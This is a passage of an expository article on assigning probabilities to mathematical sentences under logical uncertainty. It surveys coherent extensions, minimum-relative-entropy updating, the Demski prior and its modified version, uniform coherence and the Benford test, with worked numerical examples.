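The number theorist's probability of 0.9 for Fermat's Last Theorem cannot be extended coherently to every sentence over ZFC, because ZFC proves the theorem. It can be extended over pure logic, which neither proves nor refutes the theorem without axioms. But a proof of the theorem uses only finitely many axioms. Let C be their conjunction. Then "C implies Fermat's Last Theorem" is a truth of pure logic, so P(C) can be at most 0.9. To keep the 0.9, the number theorist must therefore give a probability of at least 0.1 to the claim that at least one of these axioms is false.

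The problem is worse for the digits of π. If each possible value of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit gets probability 1/10, so does the correct one. The correct value follows from a short list of basic facts about addition and multiplication, so the conjunction of those facts can have a probability of at most 1/10. But nobody doubts basic arithmetic because they are unsure about a digit of π. Dropping the axioms therefore makes these beliefs coherent only in a formal sense, and the extension theorem is most useful for claims that the theory leaves undecided.

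### Choosing among the solutions

If the beliefs are coherent, there are usually infinitely many ways to extend them, and even the probabilities of combinations of the original claims may not be determined. Hosni and Landes trace the study of such gaps to George Boole and cite the bounds that Maurice Fréchet published in 1935. If two claims have probabilities x and y, the probability that both are true lies between x + y − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of x and y. For example, if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both claims are true can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8.

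Nilsson proposes choosing the solution with the greatest *entropy*, the sum of −a(S) log a(S) over the combinations, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. If there are no beliefs to respect, this solution is the uniform distribution. Hosni and Landes describe an argument by Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská, who derived Nilsson's choice from principles of common sense, for instance that irrelevant information and the names of things should make no difference.

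For sentences of arithmetic, though, the result depends on which sentences the reasoner lists. If the list contains only A, there are two possible combinations and A gets 1/2. If it contains A and B, A is true in one of three possible combinations and gets 1/3. Listing more sentences would change the number again. Listing every sentence doesn't solve the problem, because there is then no obvious uniform distribution. Hosni and Landes mention this among the obstacles to maximising entropy on infinite domains.

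Hutter and colleagues therefore measure evenness against a *reference prior* ξ, a coherent assignment to all sentences that the reasoner adjusts as little as possible. The size of an adjustment is its *relative entropy*:

D(P‖ξ) = the sum, over all combinations S, of P(S) · log(P(S) / ξ(S))

This is 0 when P and ξ agree on every combination and positive otherwise. To compare the two assignments on the whole language, we list all the sentences, compute D for the combinations of the first m, and let m grow. D never falls as m grows, and its limit (which may be infinite) does not depend on the order of the list.

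Provided the reasoner's beliefs have an extension and ξ gives every possible combination positive probability, exactly one extension has the smallest D. It is

P(φ) = the sum, over all combinations S, of w(S) · ξ(φ ∧ S)

The weight w(S) equals P(S) / ξ(S), so it is the factor by which the method scales the combination up or down. The weights have a simple form. Each belief i has one multiplier, e^λᵢ, and w(S) is the product of the multipliers of the sentences that are true in S, divided by a constant that makes the total probability 1. The reasoner adjusts n multipliers until the n beliefs have their chosen values. (If the beliefs force a possible combination to 0, some multipliers run off to 0 or infinity, and the weights are the limits they approach.)

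Suppose the reference prior gives 0.25 to "A and B", 0.25 to "B without A" and 0.5 to "neither", so P(B) starts at 0.5. The logician wants P(A) = 0.6 and has no view about B.

| Combination | Reference prior | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| B without A | 0.25 | 0.533 | 0.133 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.267 |

The probability of B rises from 0.5 to 0.6 + 0.133, or about 0.733. Only A has a multiplier, so the two combinations without A have equal weights and share the remaining 0.4 in their old ratio of 1 to 2. Splitting the 0.4 evenly would give B a probability of 0.8, but the adjustment would be larger, with D at about 0.297 compared with 0.274 for the solution in the table (using natural logarithms). The multiplier of A is 2.4 / 0.533, or 4.5, and the odds on A grow by the same factor, from 1:3 to 3:2.

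When the reasoner sets only one probability, the method reduces to a rule that philosophers already use. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, identify it as Jeffrey conditioning, which changes the probability of A and leaves everything conditional on A, or on its negation, as it was:

P(φ) = 0.6 · ξ(φ | A) + 0.4 · ξ(φ | ¬A)

Certainty makes the calculation simpler still. If the reasoner gives every sentence on the list probability 1, all the probability must go to the combination in which all of them are true, and there is nothing left to minimise. The method becomes ordinary conditioning:

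P(φ) = ξ(φ | φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ)

For example, a logician who accepts B outright removes the "neither" row, and the probability of A doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. A reasoner can add axioms in the same way. Hutter and colleagues work in higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties, so induction needs only one axiom instead of infinitely many. A reasoner can therefore start from a prior over pure logic and condition on a finite list of axioms for arithmetic. If the axioms contradict one another, this produces no assignment.

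### Where the other probabilities come from

The logician stated only one number, and the method used it to assign a probability to every sentence in the language. Nearly all the information in those probabilities comes from the reference prior.

Hutter and colleagues explain why in their proof that the solution is unique, which splits D into two parts. The first measures how far P and ξ differ on the combinations of the chosen sentences, and the second measures how far they differ on everything else within each combination. The reasoner's beliefs restrict only the first part, so the second can shrink to 0, which happens when P(φ | S) = ξ(φ | S) for every sentence φ and every combination S that keeps a positive probability.

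Suppose the reference prior ξ gives a third sentence, C, probability 0.45, and the logician again raises A from 0.25 to 0.6. If ξ gives C probability 0.9 when A is true and 0.3 when A is false, C rises to 0.66. If C is independent of A in ξ, it stays at 0.45. If ξ gives C probability 0.15 when A is true and 0.55 when A is false, C falls to 0.31. The final probability of C therefore ranges from 0.31 to 0.66, even though all three reference priors start with the same probabilities for A and C and the logician makes the same change to A.

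The method can return any coherent assignment that includes the reasoner's chosen probabilities, except the dogmatic ones. Each of these non-dogmatic assignments can itself serve as the reference prior, and the method then returns it unchanged because no adjustment is needed.

So someone still has to choose ξ. Hutter and colleagues construct one much like the infinite mixture of completions. They list all the sentences that have a model (a structure that makes them true), pick a model for the i-th sentence, and give that model probability 1/(i(i + 1)). The resulting probabilities depend on the order of the list and the choice of models. The first sentence, for example, gets at least 1/2 whatever its content. Using only models that satisfy the Gaifman condition makes P satisfy it too, though over arithmetic this would leave nothing to choose.

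Adding beliefs one at a time can change earlier ones. Suppose the logician sets P(A) to 0.6 and later decides that P(B) should be 0.8. If the logician uses the assignment produced by the first step as the reference prior and adjusts only B, the probabilities of both combinations that contain B grow by the same factor, and P(A) rises to about 0.655. To keep P(A) at 0.6, the logician has to impose both numbers together, which gives 0.6 to "A and B", 0.2 to "B without A" and 0.2 to "neither".

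### Beliefs about how claims are related

Someone might assign Fermat's Last Theorem probability 0.95 conditional on the modularity conjecture, without a settled view on modularity. The extension theorem covers only probabilities of sentences, but a conditional probability is also a linear constraint, since P(modularity and Fermat) must equal 0.95 times P(modularity). Minimum relative entropy can handle it in the same way.

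But suppose the reasoner respects only "and", "or" and "not", and the reference prior gives 1/4 to each of the four combinations of modularity and Fermat. Oddly, setting the probability of Fermat given modularity to either 0.95 or 0.05 lowers the probability of modularity from 0.5 to about 0.38. Bas van Fraassen noticed this behaviour in 1981 in a puzzle based on the film *Private Benjamin*. Gaifman and Vasudevan report that whenever the method changes the probability of one claim given another, the second claim becomes less probable.

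They call such a method *deceptive*. A reasoner who uses it can foresee that their confidence in modularity will fall or stay the same, whatever conditional probability they adopt. If so, the present 0.5 is already too high by their own standards. An earlier objection by Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony assumed that the reasoner has probabilities about which constraints will turn up, and a defender could deny that anyone does. The charge of deceptiveness assumes only that the reasoner knows how the method works and admits that new information may arrive.

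The objection has less force against someone who is choosing a prior than against someone who is revising one, a distinction that Gaifman and Vasudevan say some past critics missed. The reference prior is a template, and the number theorist never believed its 0.5 for modularity. But the 0.38 is no more the number theorist's opinion than the 0.5 was, because it is a side effect of stating a belief about something else. The number theorist can avoid this by stating a probability for modularity too. A reasoner who wants 0.5 for modularity and 0.95 for Fermat given modularity can require P(modularity) = 0.5 and P(modularity and Fermat) = 0.475. These are probabilities of sentences, so the extension theorem applies and modularity keeps its probability of 0.5.

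### Finding out whether the beliefs clash

Solving the equations is routine once we know which combinations are impossible, but identifying them may take an unlimited search for proofs. Nilsson acknowledges that we cannot always establish that a finite set of sentences is consistent, and restricts the method to cases where we can.

A program can still detect when beliefs clash, though it cannot always confirm that they don't. It starts by treating all 2ⁿ combinations as possible and solves the equations. Then it goes through all the proofs of the theory in order. Whenever a proof refutes a combination, the program removes that combination and solves the equations again. If the equations ever have no solution, the beliefs clash, and the program can stop and report this. The logician who wants 0.6 for Con(PA′) and 0.5 for Con(PA) passes the test at first, when "A without B" still looks possible,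 and fails as soon as the program finds a proof that A implies B. The program eventually finds every clash, because a clash depends on finitely many impossible combinations and each of them has a refutation somewhere on the list of proofs.

No program can confirm every set of beliefs that has an extension. Over PA, the single belief P(φ) = 0.5 has an extension exactly when φ is undecidable. Running such a program on this belief for every sentence φ would therefore list all the undecidable sentences of PA, which is impossible.

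So a reasoner who has run the program for a year without finding a clash knows only that no short proof reveals one. The program's list of possible combinations stops changing after at most 2ⁿ deletions, so if the beliefs have an extension and the reference prior is computable in the limit, the final assignment is too. Hutter and colleagues describe how an artificial agent might reason with their method, but they call the agent fictitious because it would need many operations that no program can perform. They leave open how to approximate these operations.

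If the probabilities only have to respect "and", "or" and "not", no unlimited search is needed, because a truth table shows which combinations are impossible. The test may still be slow, since twenty beliefs produce more than a million combinations. If the equations for n beliefs have a solution, they have one that uses at most n + 1 combinations. Anyone given that solution can check it quickly, but finding it may take a long time. Finger and De Bona study algorithms for this problem in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*. The problem is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that a method guaranteed to solve it quickly would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

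### Nested beliefs

The equations become easy when the reasoner's sentences form what Hutter and colleagues call a *hierarchical* set, in which any two sentences are either incompatible or one implies the other. If each sentence is drawn as a circle containing the cases in which it is true, the circles may be nested or separate, but they never partly overlap.

The chosen numbers then have an extension exactly when they meet two conditions. They must be *eligible*, meaning that impossible sentences get 0. They must also be *subadditive*: if several incompatible sentences each imply φ, their probabilities must add up to at most the probability of φ, and to exactly that probability if φ also implies that one of them is true.

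The published theorem fails when the reasoner gives 0.9 to a sentence and 0.9 to its negation. These probabilities add up to 1.8, but the set is hierarchical and passes both checks because it has no third sentence that contains both and limits their total. Adding a tautology with probability 1 to every set fixes this, since the tautology contains both sentences and limits their total to 1.

With that repair, finding the solution takes only subtraction. Each possible combination corresponds to the part of a circle outside the smaller circles within it, so its probability is the circle's number minus the numbers for the circles directly inside. Subadditivity guarantees that the result is never negative. Twenty nested beliefs and the tautology leave at most 21 combinations to consider, instead of a million. For example, the tautology, Con(PA) and Con(PA′) form three nested circles, to which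 the cautious logician gives 1, 0.9 and 0.7. The probabilities are 0.7 for "both are true", 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 for "only Con(PA) is true" and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for "both are false", which match the logician's original numbers.

These checks are simple only for someone who already knows the logical relations. The ten possible claims about the value of a distant digit of π form a hierarchical set, and giving each a probability of 1/10 satisfies subadditivity. But these probabilities are not eligible over PA, because PA refutes nine of the ten claims, and the reasoner can find out which nine only by computing the digit.

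## What do all-purpose priors believe, and can they be steered?

Minimum relative entropy can extend a few chosen beliefs to every sentence, but it needs a reference prior. The one that Hutter and colleagues construct depends on an arbitrary order of sentences and an arbitrary choice of models. An alternative is to write down one general rule that assigns a probability to every sentence, without choosing any beliefs by hand. Such an all-purpose prior could serve as the reference prior, or a reasoner could use it directly and adjust the rule to suit their own opinions.

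### Building a theory at random

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) proposes a rule of this kind, the *Demski prior*. Each sentence φ has a positive weight μ(φ), and the weights add up to 1. In Demski's version a random grammar writes sentences symbol by symbol, so long sentences have low weights. A common simplification is to make the weight 2^(-length). The rule is then:

1. Start with a theory, which may be PA or just pure logic.
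2. Draw a sentence at random according to the weights.
3. Keep it if it is consistent with the theory and with every sentence kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
4. Return to step 2, and continue forever.

P(φ) is the probability that this procedure eventually keeps φ.

The result is coherent because the procedure builds a complete consistent extension of the starting theory. At any point, at least one of φ and ¬φ is consistent with the sentences kept so far. Both have positive weight, so with probability 1 the procedure eventually keeps one of them and then rejects the other. Theorems are always consistent with the sentences kept, so the procedure eventually keeps every theorem. P is therefore a probability distribution over complete consistent extensions, which is what Gaifman's theorem requires.

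The prior is also non-dogmatic. The first sentence drawn is φ with probability μ(φ), and the procedure keeps it unless the theory refutes it. So P(φ) is at least μ(φ) for every sentence φ that the theory does not refute. With weights of 2^(-length), a sentence of 20 symbols gets a probability of at least about one in a million. The actual probability may be far higher, because the procedure has many other chances to keep the sentence.

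No program can carry out step 3, because none can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Starting from pure logic doesn't make the prior computable. That prior gives positive probability to a finite list of basic arithmetic axioms, so a program that could compute the prior could also condition on the list. The conditioned prior would be computable and coherent over enough arithmetic to reproduce the contradiction involving the sentence D.

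The prior is computable in the limit, though. Demski's program estimates P(A) by running the procedure repeatedly. In the t-th run, it spends time t looking for a contradiction after each draw, removes the latest sentence if it finds one, and stops when it has kept A or ¬A. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so later runs miss fewer contradictions, and the fraction of runs that end with A approaches P(A). (The printed code stops as soon as it draws A or ¬A, even if it has just rejected that sentence, but Demski's explanation makes clear that it should stop only when it keeps one.) An early forum post, *prior over assertions*, contrasts this prior with those based on random programs that print data. A program can approximate those from below by adding probability whenever it finds another program with the right output. Here it must also subtract probability when a theory turns out to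 be contradictory.

### A case small enough to do by hand

Let A be Con(PA′) and B be Con(PA), so that A implies B. Suppose the only sentences are A, ¬A, B and ¬B, with equal weights.

| First sentence kept | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | B follows, so both are true |
| ¬A | 1/4 | B and ¬B are equally likely |
| B | 1/4 | A and ¬A are equally likely |
| ¬B | 1/4 | ¬A follows, so neither is true |

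"Both are true" gets 1/4 + 1/8, or 0.375. "B without A" gets 1/8 + 1/8, or 0.25, and "neither" gets the remaining 0.375. A therefore has probability 0.375 and B has 0.625.

Most mathematicians would put both numbers close to 1. The procedure has no basis for doing so, because it uses only the weights and the logical relations between sentences, and PA does not decide either statement. The full language contains many more sentences, but the rule still does not favour the true member of an undecidable pair.

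### Changing the weights

The obvious way to insert a belief is to change the weights. If we double the weight of A, its probability rises from 0.375 to 0.533. The probability of B also rises, from 0.625 to 0.7, although its weight relative to ¬B hasn't changed. Some increase might be expected, since A implies B. But the change also lowers P(B | ¬A), the probability of B if A is false, from 0.4 to about 0.357, because runs that begin with B now keep A more often, and fewer of them end in "B without A".

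To give A a probability of exactly 0.6, we would need to make its weight about 2.68 times that of each other sentence, which would give B a probability of 0.736. We found this weight by solving a quadratic equation, but the full language has no such equation. Infinitely many sentences are equivalent to A (such as "A and 0 = 0"), infinitely many more imply A or ¬A, and all of them affect A's probability. A reasoner can guarantee A a probability of at least 0.6 by giving it 0.6 of the total weight, but then everything A implies also gets at least 0.6.

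Weights make no difference to sentences that the starting theory decides, such as Fermat's Last Theorem over ZFC.

### Changing the starting axioms

A reasoner who is certain of a claim can add it to the starting theory. This gives the claim and all its consequences probability 1, but the other probabilities generally differ from those conditioning would give. *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* draws this distinction and reports that its author had earlier confused the two kinds of update.

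Suppose the logician accepts B. If the procedure starts from PA plus B, the only remaining choice is between A and ¬A, so A gets 0.5. If the procedure starts from PA and the logician then conditions on B, A gets 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. The second value is higher because conditioning counts the fact that A implied B as evidence for A, and adding B at the start does not.

The weights also affect how much a reasoner learns by conditioning. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* discusses three unrelated sentences, a, b and c, and a fourth, q, which says that exactly one of them is true. If the procedure settles q last, conditioning on q gives a, b and c probability 1/3 each. If it settles a first and q second, conditioning on q leaves a at 1/2 and gives b and c 1/4 each.

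To represent a belief short of certainty, we can choose the starting theory at random. If we start from PA plus A with probability 0.6 and from PA plus ¬A with probability 0.4, then A has probability 0.6. In the small case, B then has probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Applying the minimum-relative-entropy method to the original prior also gives A probability 0.6, but gives B probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. Changing the weight of A gave B probability 0.736. Coherence would have allowed B to stay at 0.625, but all three methods raise it. To keep it there, the logician would have to specify B's probability as well.

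### Changing the language

Weights usually depend on length, and length depends on which ideas have their own symbols. Suppose the theory implies nothing about a property F, and the symbol for "not" adds one to the length of a sentence. F(0) then has twice the weight of ¬F(0), and if no other sentences affect it, its probability is 2/3. If the language instead has a basic symbol G meaning "not F", the probability of F(0), now written ¬G(0), is 1/3. One can avoid this by defining length so that a sentence and its negation always have the same weight.

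Con(PA) is very long when written out in the symbols of arithmetic, so giving it a one-symbol name increases its weight enormously. But the name also shortens ¬Con(PA), so the procedure will tend to settle the question early, before other sentences can influence it, rather than make Con(PA) more probable. The name shortens every other sentence that mentions Con(PA) too. Choosing a language is therefore a poor way to express an opinion about one claim, though it could suit a reasoner who thinks a certain concept is important.

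### What a good prior should do

In December 2013, a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of advanced AI, tried to decide what to ask of an all-purpose prior. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, imagines a mathematician who has only a finite set of sentences in mind and lists four properties:

- A program can compute the prior for any such set, and can quickly approximate the effect of conditioning on a new axiom.
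- As the set grows to include the whole language, the probabilities approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which sentences join it.
- A sentence of length ℓ has probability at least 2^(-ℓ), unless coherence forces it to be 0.
- After conditioning on "90% of these statements are true", each of the statements has a probability of about 0.9, unless coherence demands otherwise.

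Hahn finds that the Demski prior has the required limit and the required minimum probabilities. For a finite set it is computable, but probably not quickly, and it fails the test about frequencies.

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein later wrote a longer list in *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*. Eisenstat (2015), in *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*, counts eight desiderata in it. One objection to judging a prior by such a list is that a prior can have a property that its computable approximations lack, and a real reasoner has only the approximations. For example, the Demski prior over PA gives every theorem probability 1, but a program that approximates it may give a theorem 0.3 until it finds a proof. On this view, we should test the whole procedure for assigning probabilities as it uses more and more computing time. A defender of the lists can reply that they test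 whether a prior is worth trying to approximate. That seems a reasonable use, but passing the test is little evidence of what a reasoner's estimates will be next year.

*Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* separates the problem of choosing a coherent prior from the problem of using a fast calculation to predict the result of a slower one. The number theorist of 1990 had the second problem. Demski suggests that approximations may help with it, because a program that has not had time to find a proof treats a theorem like an undecidable sentence. Such a program could assign Fermat's Last Theorem a probability of 0.9 for a while if the weights happened to favour it, but convergence in the limit would equally allow 0.2.

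### Drawing programs instead of sentences

PA has infinitely many induction axioms, and a reasoner may want to give positive probability to all of them being true without assuming them from the start. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, explains that the Demski prior gives this probability 0 because it treats the axioms independently. A reasoner who starts from pure logic with this prior therefore can't come to accept PA by conditioning on it.

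This problem depends on the language. No consistent sentence in the language of arithmetic implies all the induction axioms. But Demski's original language has unlimited spare predicate symbols, and one of them can stand for "is a true sentence of arithmetic". A finite list of axioms can describe how truth works for "and", "not" and "for all", and one more can state that every induction axiom is true. Joined with some basic arithmetic, these axioms form a single long sentence that implies all of PA, so in that language PA has at least the weight of this sentence.

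The *modified Demski prior* solves the problem without extra vocabulary. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues draw random programs by feeding coin tosses to a universal computer, one that can run any program. They read each program's output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the theory so far, they add it to the theory. Otherwise, they discard the whole list. Then they draw another program.

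Some program of finite length k prints all the axioms of PA. The first draw produces this program with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ, so PA has at least that probability, and a reasoner can condition on PA. The same holds for any consistent list that a program can print. For example, one program lists Con(PA), Con(PA′) and so on, adding a new consistency statement each time. A logician can make the entire series more probable by giving that program a shorter code. The minimum probability of a single sentence now depends on the shortest program that prints only that sentence, so a long but repetitive sentence may have a much higher minimum than before.

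*Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* compares the modified prior with Ray Solomonoff's universal semimeasure, which predicts a sequence of bits by treating it as the output of a random program. The post adds a predicate for the bits to the language of PA and proves that the modified prior gives every finite sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the semimeasure gives it. The modified prior also gives positive probability to some possibilities that have probability 0 under the semimeasure. One is that the bits record the truth values of all arithmetical sentences in order. The modified prior gives this positive probability because one program can list sentences that state it, although no single infinite sequence of this kind needs to have positive probability. The semimeasure gives it 0 because a program fed random bits has probability 0 of printing a complete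 consistent extension of PA.

Infinite lists make the prior harder to approximate with a known error. If a program has not yet printed φ, running it for longer does not show whether it ever will. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* regards this as a fundamental obstacle and questions whether infinite lists need positive probability. A reasoner who has checked many of a program's outputs could become confident in the next one while still giving the whole infinite list probability 0. That would be enough for most purposes, but not for conditioning on PA as a whole.

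### Requiring good estimates along the way

Garrabrant and colleagues also propose a condition on the approximations themselves, called *uniform coherence* (later renamed inductive coherence, as MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* notes). Let Mₙ(φ) be a program's estimate for φ at stage n. A sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … is *quickly computable* if some program prints them in order and reaches φₙ within a time that is polynomial in n. The estimates are uniformly coherent over a theory T if:

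1. Mₙ(⊥) approaches 0, where ⊥ is a contradiction.
2. Mₙ(φₙ) converges whenever the sequence is quickly computable and T proves that each φₙ implies φₙ₊₁.
3. Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and, for every n, T proves that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

The sentences change as n grows, so the program can't wait until it has proved each one. If every φₙ is a theorem, we can take both ψₙ and χₙ to be ⊥, and the third condition makes Mₙ(φₙ) approach 1. This holds even if the proofs grow so fast that no program could find the n-th proof by stage n. The conditions also cover sequences that repeat one sentence forever, so they imply that the estimates converge to a coherent prior.

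Longer lists of alternatives can be handled by grouping. Suppose exactly one of a, b, c and d is true. In the limit, the estimates for a, b and "c or d" add up to 1, and so do those for c, d and "neither c nor d". Adding these two sums and subtracting the estimates for "c or d" and its negation, which also add up to 1, shows that the estimates for a, b, c and d add up to 1. In the same way, the sum of the estimates for the ten possible values of the 10ⁿ-th digit of π approaches 1 as n grows, long before the program can compute the digit. However, uniform coherence doesn't require each estimate to be near 1/10.

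*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) gives an example closer to Con(PA). For each n, PA can prove "no PA proof of up to 10ⁿ symbols ends in a contradiction" by checking every proof up to that length, so the estimates for these sentences approach 1. The estimate for Con(PA) can still settle at 0.7.

### Why the modified prior meets the condition

At stage n, the approximation draws 2ⁿ random programs and runs each for 2ⁿ steps. It accepts a program's list of sentences unless a proof of length up to 2ⁿ reveals a contradiction with what it has already accepted. It also rejects a list if some sentence and its negation would each lead to a detectable contradiction, since it might otherwise end up unable to accept either. Mₙ(φ) is the probability that φ is among the accepted sentences.

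Suppose a program w quickly prints a sequence of theorems (φₙ). The probability that w is drawn approaches 1 as the number of draws grows. Because w prints only theorems, it can be rejected only if an earlier list contains an undetected contradiction. Only finitely many programs are drawn before w, and every contradiction among their lists has a finite proof, so the approximation eventually finds them all and accepts w. It then accepts φₙ as part of w's list without having to prove φₙ.

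For the third condition, we take a program that prints "exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true" for every n. The approximation eventually accepts this list for the same reason. It must also decide each of the three sentences separately. A program can print φₙ alone if it contains the number n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so each draw produces such a program with probability at least about a constant times 1/n². With 2ⁿ draws, programs for φₙ, ¬φₙ and the other sentences are all almost certain to appear. The approximation therefore accepts or rejects each of the three, and its check for contradictions leaves exactly one accepted. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* credits this result mainly to Fallenstein.

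The guarantee concerns the stage at which the estimates improve, and a single stage can take exponential time or longer. An anonymous reviewer whom Soares answers complained that the search through proofs would become unmanageably large before producing any reasonable probabilities, and wanted natural examples where the method does better than earlier priors. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness but said that the aim was an ideal method, which did not need to be practical.

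Uniform coherence holds for any universal computer, so a reasoner can choose one that gives short codes to programs expressing their beliefs. The choice affects both the final probabilities of undecidable sentences and how soon the estimates reflect a pattern. Each draw produces a given program of length k with probability about 2⁻ᵏ, so shortening the code for a pattern by ten bits makes it about a thousand times more likely to be drawn. If the program lists only theorems, the estimates become correct sooner with the shorter code, but if the program lists a false claim that the theory can refute, the approximation may accept the whole list until it finds the contradiction.

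## Can a prior carry belief between a general claim and its instances?

A reasoner can make a prior favour a pattern by giving the pattern a short program. This is useful only if belief in the pattern carries over to the cases it covers, and if checking cases changes belief in the pattern. Mathematicians reason in both directions, but coherence doesn't guarantee that a prior will support either one. Most mathematicians would give probability 0.9 to any statement on a list if told that 90% of the statements are true, and they would trust a law more after checking it for a million numbers.

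### From a frequency to a single case

Suppose there are 10¹⁰⁰ statements, φ(1), φ(2) and so on, with no logical connection between them, and each has the same sentence weight as its negation. The Demski prior, which draws sentences at random and keeps the consistent ones, then gives each statement a probability of 1/2. Hahn reports Paul Christiano's observation that even after the reasoner learns that exactly 90% of the statements are true, the prior still gives about 0.5 to the statements with short descriptions.

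In nearly all runs of the procedure where the 90% claim holds, the procedure drew the claim itself early on, because fair coins would almost never make 90% of so many statements true by luck. It then keeps settling statements with fair coins. Once it has settled about 2 × 10⁹⁹ of them, about half of those are false, which uses up the 10% that the claim allows to be false, so all the remaining statements must be true.

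So the first fifth of the statements settled have probability 0.5, and the rest are practically certain. The average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, as coherence requires. If the procedure settled the statements in a uniformly random order, each one would have probability 0.9. But the procedure tends to draw short sentences first, so φ(1) and φ(c) are nearly always in the first fifth, where c is the last hundred digits of the integer part of π × 7^(7^(7^7)). The only special thing about c seems to be that we can describe it briefly.

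The Demski prior gives φ(1) a probability of about 0.5 whether 60% or 99.9% of the statements are true. A reasoner who thinks that nearly all conjectures of a certain kind are true therefore can't count on raising the probability of a particular conjecture by stating this belief as a frequency. The effect is weakest for conjectures with short statements, and the conjectures people care about usually have short statements. Mathematical experience could justify some extra suspicion of simple cases, since exceptions are often small (2 is the only even prime), but the prior's 0.5 doesn't reflect any such experience.

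### Three suggested repairs

Christiano suggested defining the prior as the coherent assignment that maximises a quantity like entropy, mainly because this might be easier to compute. In the simplest version, each sentence φ contributes −μ(φ) · P(φ) · log P(φ). (Hahn's formula lacks the minus sign, without which the maximum would push probabilities towards 0 and 1.) This version doesn't solve the 90% problem by itself. Suppose there are just two statements and their negations, the two statements' probabilities must average 0.9, and the shorter statement has ten times the weight of the other. Because uncertainty about a heavier sentence counts for more, nearly all the doubt again falls on the shorter statement, which gets a probability of about 0.8 while the other gets almost exactly 1.

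Hahn finds it most promising to change what the reasoner learns. The reasoner would condition on "a φ(i) drawn at random according to the sentence weights is true with probability 90%" instead of "90% of the φ(i) are true". Short statements have most of the weight, and most of that weight must now belong to true statements. A language cannot ordinarily refer to the weights of its own sentences, but Hahn thinks extra symbols and coherence conditions could make this possible.

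However, the new claim means something different from the original. Counting the true statements gives their ordinary frequency, which doesn't determine the weighted one. The weighted claim can also imply too much. If φ(1) alone had more than a tenth of the total weight, it would have to be true, since the false statements together have exactly a tenth.

The last suggestion uses compression. A sequence in which 90% of the statements are true is more predictable than fair coin tosses, so a good code needs only about 0.47 bits per statement. One could therefore replace the φ(i) with a shorter list of statements ψ(i) that determine them. If the procedure settled the ψ(i) with fair coins, a typical φ(i) would be true about 90% of the time. Hahn suggests that drawing whole groups of sentences, or favouring sentences that express a lot, might bring this about automatically, but considers this approach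 less promising than changing the claim. None of the three suggestions was a finished proposal.

### Learning a frequency from examples

In Hahn's example, somebody tells the reasoner the frequency. More often, a mathematician has to estimate it from already settled cases. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, propose a test of this ability based on Benford's law. Under this law, the first digit of many naturally occurring numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 0.301 for d = 1. The powers of 3 provably follow the law.

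The test uses enormous powers of 3, written with arrows. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it. So 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s. Probably nobody will ever know its first digit. A sensible person asked for a quick probability that the digit is 1 would treat the number like any other power of 3 and answer 0.301.

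A program passes the *Benford test* if the probability it assigns to "the first digit of 3↑…↑3 is 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as the number of arrows grows, under a time limit too short to calculate the digits. The test depends on these numbers following Benford's law, which seems likely but is unproved. Any other sequence that grows fast enough and follows the law would also work.

A program could pass by having 0.301 written into it, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general version. They call a family of sentences an *irreducible pattern* with probability p if no quick program can pick out members that are true noticeably more or less often than p. More exactly, ZFC must prove or refute every sentence in the family, and a program must be able to recognise the members quickly. If a quick program W selects some of the members, then the frequency r of true sentences among the first m selected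 must satisfy

|r − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m

Here K(W) is the length of W in bits and c is a constant for the whole family. The bound shrinks slowly enough that independent random tosses would satisfy it with probability 1, for some c. A program passes the *generalised Benford test* if its probabilities approach p along every irreducible pattern. This is also relevant to Hahn's number c. A quick program that selects members with short descriptions is one of the selectors W, so if the pattern is irreducible, those members are true about as often as the others.

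The paper gives an algorithm that passes. To estimate the probability of the N-th sentence, it tries the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each value, it looks for a simple class of sentences that contains the N-th one and in which the proportion of truths, among the earlier members it has had time to settle, is close to that value. It also checks whether the proportion differs in any subclass that contains the sentence and that a short program can define. A value scores well if the proportion stays close to it in some simple class and in each of these subclasses, and the algorithm returns the value with the best score. People use reference classes such as "powers of 3" in the same way, but the algorithm's search is far too slow for practical use.

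A reasoner's prior doesn't affect the limits this test requires. A reasoner may start out thinking that the digit 1 is rare, but to pass the test they must end up assigning it a probability near 0.301. The prior can still affect early estimates and the probabilities of sentences that belong to no irreducible pattern.

Unlike the Demski prior, the algorithm is not designed to satisfy the probability axioms, even in the limit. MIRI reported at the time that its researchers could get coherence in the limit and good frequencies separately, but found it difficult to get both at once. Logical inductors, introduced later in 2016, have both properties, because a betting strategy could otherwise profit from frequencies that stayed wrong.

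### Assuming independence

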